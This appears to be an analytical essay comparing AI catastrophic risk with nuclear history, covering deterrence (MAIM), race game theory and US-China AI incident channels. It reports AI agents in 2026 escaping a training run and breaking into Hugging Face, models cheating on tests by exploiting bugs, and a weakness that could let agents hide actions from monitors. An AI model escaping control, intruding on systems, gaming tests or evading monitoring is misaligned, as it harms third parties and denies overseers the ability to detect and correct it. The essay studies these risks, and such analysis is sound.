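It is much harder to explain how agents that could break into one company could go on to cause an irreversible catastrophe, and why nobody would stop them on the way. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, a prominent voice on AI safety, told the news agency AFP that fears of extinction are not about current systems, according to Gulf News' *AI researchers warn superintelligence could threaten humanity*. He thinks human misuse is the greater danger over the next year or two.

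The July attack resembles the Goldsboro bomber crash, which came close to causing an accidental nuclear explosion but was much further from causing a nuclear war. The escape on 20 September looks like an ordinary accident, since one agent reached one chatbot and people ended the run the same day. Too little is public about the incidents at Meta and Google to classify them.

### No AI Hiroshima

After August 1945, few people doubted what an atomic bomb could do to a city. Days after the bombing of Hiroshima, Freda Kirchwey, editor of the American magazine *The Nation*, argued in an editorial titled *One World or None* that humanity would sooner or later be destroyed unless a powerful international body took charge of the bomb. A 1946 bestseller of the same title collected essays by scientists and other public figures. *This AI Panic Is Nothing New*, an article in *The Nation*, recalls both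 the editorial and the book while comparing that moment with the present.

No event has done the same for AI, and experts disagree about whether the worst outcomes are possible at all. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10%. Geoffrey Hinton, one of the field's founders, says he has no idea how to estimate the probability of extinction, so he puts it at 50%. Clément Delangue, chief executive of Hugging Face, which the agents attacked, puts the probability of an existential catastrophe near zero. Hussein Abbass, a computing professor in Australia, calls such percentages "absolutely unscientific" and thinks people can still manage the situation.

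Nuclear forecasters also disagree by large factors, but mostly about how likely a war is. Specialists convened by the Federation of American Scientists described the catastrophic risks of nuclear use as certain and comparatively well understood, and those of AI as uncertain, changing, and spread across military and civilian life.

Some sceptics suspect the motives behind the warnings. The science writer Philip Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, argues that the AI industry has imposed the story that AI could destroy humanity. Others point out that OpenAI and Anthropic are expected to sell shares to the public soon, and that frightening claims make their products look powerful. Commercial motives may help explain what executives say, but they are a poor explanation for the warnings of Russell, an academic, or Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September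 and accused the company of gambling with people's lives.

Garton Ash, a historian, cites a Chatham House paper which concludes that it will take a major crisis to bring about global coordination on AI. He thinks even that is too optimistic, because companies are competing for profit while the United States and China compete for power. Finkel expects that if governments wait, something serious will happen, and that with luck it will be bad enough to shock them into acting but not catastrophic, such as a week in which people can't withdraw money from their banks.

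Nuclear history supports Garton Ash's doubts. The Baruch Plan for international control failed sixteen months after Hiroshima, although its American and Soviet negotiators knew what the bomb had done. The AI incidents of 2026 have so far produced even less. Major AI companies signed a non-binding agreement at the White House to develop AI responsibly.

### Whether small failures teach about large ones

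AI has one clear advantage over nuclear weapons, which is that its managers can watch it fail and still be there to correct it. In *Calls for AI regulation grow as experts warn of dystopian future* (Rao, 2026), one of the field's "godfathers" argues that people should approach AI like other critical technologies, such as medicine or aviation. Both became safer largely because people studied what had gone wrong. The table compares the AI failures of 2026 with nuclear war on the conditions that trial and error needs.

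| Condition | Nuclear war between major powers | AI failures in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| People survive the failure and can correct it | No | Yes |
| Failures are frequent | None so far | More than 80 at OpenAI alone, by California's account |
| People can trace the cause | No case to trace | Mostly, from logs |
| Failures resemble the one that people fear | No case to compare | In dispute |

There is some evidence that OpenAI learned. By the state's account, it found out about the July attack from Hugging Face, days after the attack began. In September its own monitoring caught an escape within minutes. But the July attack had a clear forerunner. In 2025 METR showed that AI models cheat on tests by exploiting bugs, and that telling them not to made almost no difference, as Infosecurity Magazine's *You Are Not the Target of AI Agents* recounts. A year later agents did much the same thing, but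 through another company's systems.

In this case the small failure was a good guide to the larger one, but the people who could have used it did not do enough. In *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe*, Akhil Bhardwaj expects this pattern to continue and thinks that, without more care, a loss of control will eventually shut down a power grid or a water system. He sees the small failures as early versions of the large one, which companies can prevent if they study them properly.

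None of the 80 or so losses of control caused a catastrophe, but this is limited reassurance. The arithmetic is almost the same as for 81 years without nuclear war. If each loss of control had the same chance of ending in catastrophe, the one-in-twenty test rules out only chances above about 3.7%. If the chance was 1%, there was a 45% chance that none of the 80 would cause a catastrophe, and there would be a 55% chance of a catastrophe in the next 80. OpenAI could have another 80 within a year or so. Exame notes that measuring such failures helps people build protections but gives no rate for a future catastrophe.

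The calculation also assumes that the next 80 will be like the last, which pessimists reject. If Russell is right that current systems can't cause extinction, the chance of extinction per failure has been zero so far. It could rise with a later model, and the record of earlier models would not show the increase.

Pessimists can also point to concealment. Engineers learn from the failures they can see, and more capable systems may be better at hiding theirs. The review by METR and Redwood found a weakness that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. METR's account of the July attack has gaps because the logs did not capture all of the activity, and the investigators needed other AI agents to help read the logs they had. If concealment improves faster than monitoring, known failures will fall while the danger grows, and managers could easily mistake this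 for progress.

One way to judge between these views is to check whether engineers can predict a new model's failures from its predecessor's. The step from cheating on tests in 2025 to the attack in 2026 suggests they can, at least when the change in ability is modest. But this is a single example, and investigators could largely reconstruct how those systems behaved.

Learning also takes time, and AI developers may get less of it between failures than governments had between nuclear crises. OpenAI resumed training eleven days after the September escape, before the outside reviewers had verified its repairs. Its engineers may not have needed longer. But if a new generation of models arrives before people have checked the fixes for the last one, they will learn much less from failures than they could, even though the failures will still be frequent and survivable.

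### The comparison with nuclear winter

*Today's AI Threat*, a 2024 essay by scholars at Stanford's Center for International Security and Cooperation, argues that AI resembles nuclear winter more than a nuclear attack, because its harm spreads through connected systems in ways that are uncertain and hard to follow. Its examples are disinformation that makes people distrust one another, social media algorithms that increase polarisation, and synthetic media that damage democratic debate. The essay responds to a 2023 statement in which hundreds of researchers and executives ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. It warns that treating AI as a single all-or-nothing threat could revive the thinking that made the nuclear arms race so dangerous.

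The history of nuclear winter gives this some support. Scientists first described the effect in the early 1980s, when the United States and the Soviet Union already had tens of thousands of warheads. Planners had studied blast and fallout for more than thirty years and missed what might be the weapons' deadliest consequence. AI could also have a serious harmful effect that researchers have missed, and sandbox tests would not reveal it.

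Nuclear winter, however, would follow from a nuclear war, so governments that prevent the war also prevent the winter. Gradual harm from AI has no such starting point, so the comparison offers little guidance on how to prevent it. A society may also be able to recover from polarisation and disinformation. To establish that these harms are irreversible, the Stanford scholars would need to show that there is a point beyond which recovery fails, as there is for crops under a darkened sky.

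Both pictures can be true. The Irish Times' *Why the world must agree to regulate AI* (2026) lists widespread disruption alongside specific dangers, such as the design of lethal pathogens and attacks on the computer systems that almost everything depends on. The agents that broke into Hugging Face made such attacks look less remote than they did in 2024.

If the Stanford scholars are even partly right, trial and error helps least with AI's gradual harms. Hugging Face could trace its attackers through a log of their actions. No such log exists for a slow loss of trust in elections or news, which has many possible causes besides AI. The harm from DDT took decades to establish, even though researchers could measure DDT in soil and animals.

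## Deterrence between AI powers

Rival governments might keep one another from racing to build dangerous AI, as nuclear powers kept one another from starting a war. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, made the best-known case for this. Dan Hendrycks co-founded the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang is now Meta's chief AI officer. They call their idea Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction (MAD), and think it already describes relations between the leading AI powers. The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

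1. A state close to decisive superiority in AI threatens its rivals' survival.
2. Those rivals can find its project and disable it.
3. Every government knows this, so none dares to race.

### Each premise and its nuclear counterpart

The first premise is that a state with a superintelligent AI might invent weapons that left its rivals at its mercy or, if it lost control of the AI, endanger every country. A rival therefore has a reason to stop the project whether it expects the project to succeed or fail. But this threat is still a forecast, whereas Hiroshima demonstrated the atomic bomb's power.

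For the second premise, Hendrycks and colleagues describe a series of escalating attacks by a rival. Its spies read a developer's messages. Insiders or hackers then quietly corrupt the developer's training data or model weights. If that isn't enough, the rival openly attacks the cooling systems or power supply, then fires missiles at the data centres. It may also threaten things unrelated to AI. Burying a data centre would make construction take three to five times as long and raise the total cost to several hundred billion dollars, and hackers and insiders could still attack it.

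| Question | Nuclear deterrence | MAIM |
|---|---|---|
| What does the threat cover? | Cities and armed forces | Data, model weights, chips, power supply |
| How do rivals detect a violation? | Sensors pick up missile launches within minutes | Spies and satellites look for signs over months |
| Whom do they blame? | Usually the country the missiles came from | Hackers can hide, and a company may own the project |
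| Where is the red line? | Clearest at the first nuclear detonation | Somewhere in a gradual increase in ability |
| What does retaliation do? | Destroys much of the attacker's society | Delays or ruins the project |

A state that starts a nuclear war risks losing its cities, whereas one whose AI project is sabotaged may lose only the project. Suppose a project costs 1 and would be worth 100 if it succeeded. If sabotage stopped nine attempts in ten, an attempt would still return 10 on average. Sabotage would have to work more than 99% of the time before the average return fell below the cost. Threats against other assets could add a punishment beyond losing the project, but they also raise the risk of war.

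MAD deters states from using a weapon, while MAIM is meant to deter them from building one, so its closest nuclear precedent is the preventive attack on a bomb programme. Hendrycks and colleagues note that the philosopher Bertrand Russell proposed such an attack on the Soviet Union, and that the United States seriously considered crippling China's programme in the early 1960s. The United States did not attack, and China tested a bomb in 1964. Hendrycks and colleagues also compare covert sabotage to Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear facilities. Iran went on enriching uranium, much as Iraq went on seeking a bomb after Israel's air strike of 1981. These cases suggest that governments hesitate to attack a strong rival's programme, and that attacks on weaker countries may only delay theirs.

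### Objections and replies

Peter Wildeford, a forecaster who writes about AI policy, argued in 2025 that MAIM lacks much of what made nuclear deterrence work. Rivals can't see each other's progress well, can't be sure that sabotage would be decisive, and have no clear threshold for acting.

The threshold is hard to draw because the same data centre can serve customers and train a dangerous model. Hendrycks and colleagues worry most about an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems design their successors without human involvement. But AI can take over research one task at a time, so the two sides could disagree about when a recursion began. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend inspections, partly so that nobody attacks ordinary AI services by mistake. Defenders of MAIM can also point out that Pakistan deliberately keeps its nuclear thresholds vague. Vague thresholds may work when the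 government being deterred controls its own forces and can stay well clear of the line, but an AI company might cross a line before its own government noticed.

A hidden project undermines the threat more directly, because rivals can't sabotage a project they haven't found. Hendrycks and colleagues propose espionage and, more speculatively, AI inspectors that would report only whether a site had broken an agreement. These inspectors could disclose less about the site than human inspectors would, but both governments would first have to trust the AI.

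Hendrycks and colleagues also point out that training runs are unpredictable even without attacks, which helps saboteurs avoid detection. But this weakens deterrence, since a developer who mistakes sabotage for a bug won't feel threatened. A developer could also mistake a bug for sabotage, and its government could then retaliate against a rival that did nothing. Hendrycks and colleagues do say that each side's readiness to attack must be common knowledge. Governments could announce that readiness while hiding individual attacks, but the other side would still have to guess which failures were deliberate.

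If each successful attack sets a project back three months, the saboteur has to succeed every three months to keep it from advancing. Hendrycks and colleagues say the standoff isn't meant to last for decades, and they expect governments to use the time to agree on ways to check each other. Delay would be useful if they did, but the Baruch Plan failed during a four-year American nuclear monopoly, so extra time doesn't guarantee an agreement.

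The most serious objection is that sabotage could start a war, because missiles aimed at American or Chinese data centres would hit the territory of a nuclear-armed state. Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to agree in advance what each step of escalation means, to develop cyberattacks so that missiles are unnecessary, and to build large data centres far from cities. These measures would reduce the damage and the risk of misreading, but they would not remove the pressure to act early. If a project becomes harder to stop as it nears completion, its rivals may attack on weak evidence, and its developers have a reason to hurry.

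A threat also works only if the threatened side can comply in time. If a government gives in and orders 20 data centres to stop, and each independently has a 95% chance of stopping within a day, there is a 64% chance that at least one will still be running after that day. The rival can't tell slow compliance from a broken promise. In 1962 the American notice about depth charges never reached the submarine B-59, and by California's account OpenAI took two hours to stop the training run from which an agent escaped in September 2026. Hendrycks and colleagues mention joint off-switches, which might solve this if both governments trusted them.

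MAIM offers little protection against gradual AI risk, a danger that Hendrycks and colleagues also describe. There is no single project to attack, and sabotage would cut off systems people had come to depend on.

### Why a shared danger may not stop a race

Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, uses a game-theoretic model to argue that governments would not hold back without a threat of sabotage, however terrible the danger from AI.

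He starts with a nuclear first strike. Let p be the chance that the strike disarms the rival, V the value of the prize if it does, D the damage from retaliation if it doesn't, and I the cost of attacking. On average, attacking is worth pV − (1 − p)D − I. Waiting keeps the peace, which counts as 0. The two are equal when

V* = (I + (1 − p)D)/p

A strike makes sense only if the prize is worth more than V*. A higher D raises V*, which is how retaliation deters. Tan calls V* proportional to D, but V* doesn't quite double when D doubles, because the term I stays the same. The argument doesn't depend on exact proportionality.

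In the AI race, p becomes the chance that a newly deployed AI stays under control, V the value of deploying first, and D the damage if control fails. The payoff from deploying has the same form as before. But Tan assumes that if one player waits, the other deploys, takes the whole prize and runs the same risk of disaster. Waiting is therefore worth −(1 − p)D. That term appears on both sides and cancels, leaving V* = I/p. With I = 1 and D = 100:

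| p | V* for a nuclear first strike | V* for deploying AI |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 12 | 1.1 |
| 0.5 | 102 | 2 |
| 0.1 | 910 | 10 |

Suppose that the prize is worth 50 and p is 0.5. Deploying is worth 25 − 50 − 1, or −26, while waiting is worth −50. A rational player deploys even though it expects to lose by doing so. Tan calls the range of prizes for which this happens, here from 2 to 102, the "suicide region". If D rises to 1,000, the range runs from 2 to 1,002. The greater danger makes deployment a worse idea without making anyone more reluctant. (A sign is the wrong way round in his proof that the region grows with D, but the result is correct.)

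A player that thinks it is more careful than its rival has even more reason to race. Suppose it thinks it has a 60% chance of keeping control and its rival has a 50% chance. If D is 100, deploying first reduces its expected loss from disaster by 10, so racing would be worth the cost of 1 even if the AI were worth nothing. Tan says the heads of Anthropic, xAI and OpenAI have justified their companies' work in roughly this way.

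These conclusions depend heavily on the assumption that the rival will deploy anyway. Let r be the chance that it does. Waiting is then worth −r(1 − p)D, and the threshold becomes (I + (1 − r)(1 − p)D)/p. With p at 0.5:

| Chance that the rival deploys if you wait | V* when D = 100 | V* when D = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 102 | 1,002 |
| 50% | 52 | 502 |
| 90% | 12 | 102 |
| 100% | 2 | 2 |

The size of the danger is irrelevant only if a player is certain what its rival will do. If the prize is worth 50 and D is 100, each player should wait as long as it thinks the chance that the other will deploy is below 52%. Expecting the rival to deploy can lead it to deploy, and expecting it to wait can lead it to wait, as in Schelling's account of surprise attack. Tan notes that Abraham, Kavner and Moon found in 2025 that mutual restraint can be stable when the harm from losing control of AI exceeds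 the advantage of being first. He replies that their players can still choose whether to race, while his are already racing. The disagreement is therefore largely about whether a government that sees its rival accelerating still thinks the rival might stop.

Tan's contrast also oversimplifies the nuclear case by treating waiting as safe. If a government at p = 0.5 thought it had a 40% chance of suffering the same damage by waiting, V* for a first strike would fall from 102 to 22, so fear of the rival can weaken restraint in the nuclear case too.

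Tan also assumes that the winner takes nearly everything. If the loser kept a share S of the value, the AI threshold would be I/((1 − 2S)p). A share of 40% would raise it from 2 to 10. Closing the suicide region entirely in this example would take a share of about 49.5%, almost an equal split. Chinese models have trailed American ones by months rather than years, so a permanent lead isn't the obvious forecast. Those who expect one think that AI research by AI systems would change the pattern. Another simplification reduces the incentive to race, because the player who loses to a successful rival gets zero rather than a loss. A government that feared conquest would have more reason to race than Tan's players do.

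Tan predicts that smaller disasters won't slow the race. OpenAI paused some training twice after agents escaped from its tests in 2026, so such incidents can have some effect. Both pauses were short, though, and a company can pause for repairs while still trying to win the race.

Unlike a shared disaster, sabotage harms only the player who races, so the loss doesn't cancel out. If a racer expected to lose 50 from sabotage, the threshold would rise from 2 back to 102. This is the best formal reason to take MAIM seriously. But deterrence requires a penalty that is both large and likely, and the easiest sabotage to carry out does only limited damage.

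### How AI could weaken nuclear deterrence

AI could also make nuclear war more likely by undermining the forces that deter it. Hendrycks and colleagues describe how AI might find submarines by making the ocean "transparent", locate mobile missile launchers, or make missile defences good enough to stop a weakened retaliation. Each of these raises p in Tan's nuclear formula, where the prize needed to justify a first strike falls from 910 at p = 0.1 to 12 at p = 0.9.

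To prevent retaliation by submarine, an attacker would have to destroy every submarine, not just most of them. If a country has ten at sea and its rival has an independent 90% chance of destroying each one, the rival destroys all ten only 35% of the time. At 99% each, it destroys them all 90% of the time. The chances may not be independent, because a method that finds one submarine may find every submarine of that type. Still, an attacker couldn't rehearse the whole strike, and AI might help submarines avoid detection.

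A government that fears a rival can track its submarines may put more missiles on launch on warning or allow more officers to fire. Either step would make a false alarm more dangerous, even if the fear was mistaken.

Hendrycks and colleagues also mention a "fog of war machine", an AI that produces elaborate deceptions about what a state intends or can do. Deceiving several sources at once could defeat the kind of cross-check that exposed NORAD's false warning of June 1980.

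The United States and China have begun to address part of this danger. In November 2024 they agreed to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026). The official American wording was narrower. It affirmed human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, which would still allow AI to sort the evidence those humans see.

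After President Trump and President Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks included this agreement. Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that without clear limits, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on machine recommendations. If commanders approved whatever the machine recommended, human control would not be an independent safeguard.

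### The AI incident channel and the 1963 hotline

If MAIM became normal, an accident could look like sabotage. American AI agents might break into a Chinese data centre the way OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and officials in Beijing would have to guess whether Washington had ordered it. In September 2026 the two governments agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits.

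Earlier talks, held in Switzerland in 2024, went badly. The Los Angeles Times reports that the Chinese delegation treated American worries about runaway AI as almost theoretical and turned the conversation to export controls. Jake Sullivan, then the US national security adviser, said that Chinese officials naturally see American proposals for limits as "a trap". The Trump administration showed little interest in talks until 2026, when the hacking ability of Anthropic's model Mythos alarmed both governments.

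ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the official texts of September, which are almost identical, except that the White House writes "Super Intelligence" where Beijing writes "AI". The governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree* (2026). The Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News reports that Bessent and the Chinese vice premier He Lifeng led the first dialogue that month.

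Rivalry over chips continued alongside the talks. On 16 November the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips, and Beijing objected. Three days later Xi told Trump that the two countries should ensure AI always remains under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), a report in Chinese state media. On 20 November Trump announced that the two countries would set up "joint guardrails" on AI. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) notes that he did not say what they would contain or when they would apply.

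The hotline of 1963 was easier to design than one for AI incidents would be, because it needed only teleprinters and two leaders who wanted to use them. Each government also had a fair idea of what its own forces were doing, but a government may not know that one of its companies has caused an AI incident. The company may not know at first either, as the attack on Hugging Face showed.

Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, said in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that each country would first need to make its major AI companies report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before they tell each other, and probably assign technical staff to the work. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, expects them to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack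 that shuts down a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson said both leaders should hear quickly about an incident involving nuclear command.

This would resemble the nuclear risk reduction centres of 1987 more than the hotline, because the centres' staff exchange notices under agreed rules. A notice cannot prove that an intrusion was accidental. As the nuclear policy specialist LaRoche wrote in an essay quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, it is unclear how either government would assure the other that a deliberate attack wasn't under way. The hotline couldn't prove sincerity either, but an early explanation can still give a frightened government a reason to wait.

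Chan considers an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely" in the foreseeable future. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks September's modest results may be near the most the relationship allows, because China is close enough behind the United States to believe it can catch up. Triolo says the channel could stay useful when relations are bad, but whether it lasts would depend on how the two sides protect sensitive information.

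The two governments scheduled the next round of the AI dialogue for 27 November 2026. In the weeks before it, analysts were still asking what would count as an incident and who would answer a call at each end, a real concern because American hotline calls to China had failed in 1999 and 2001.
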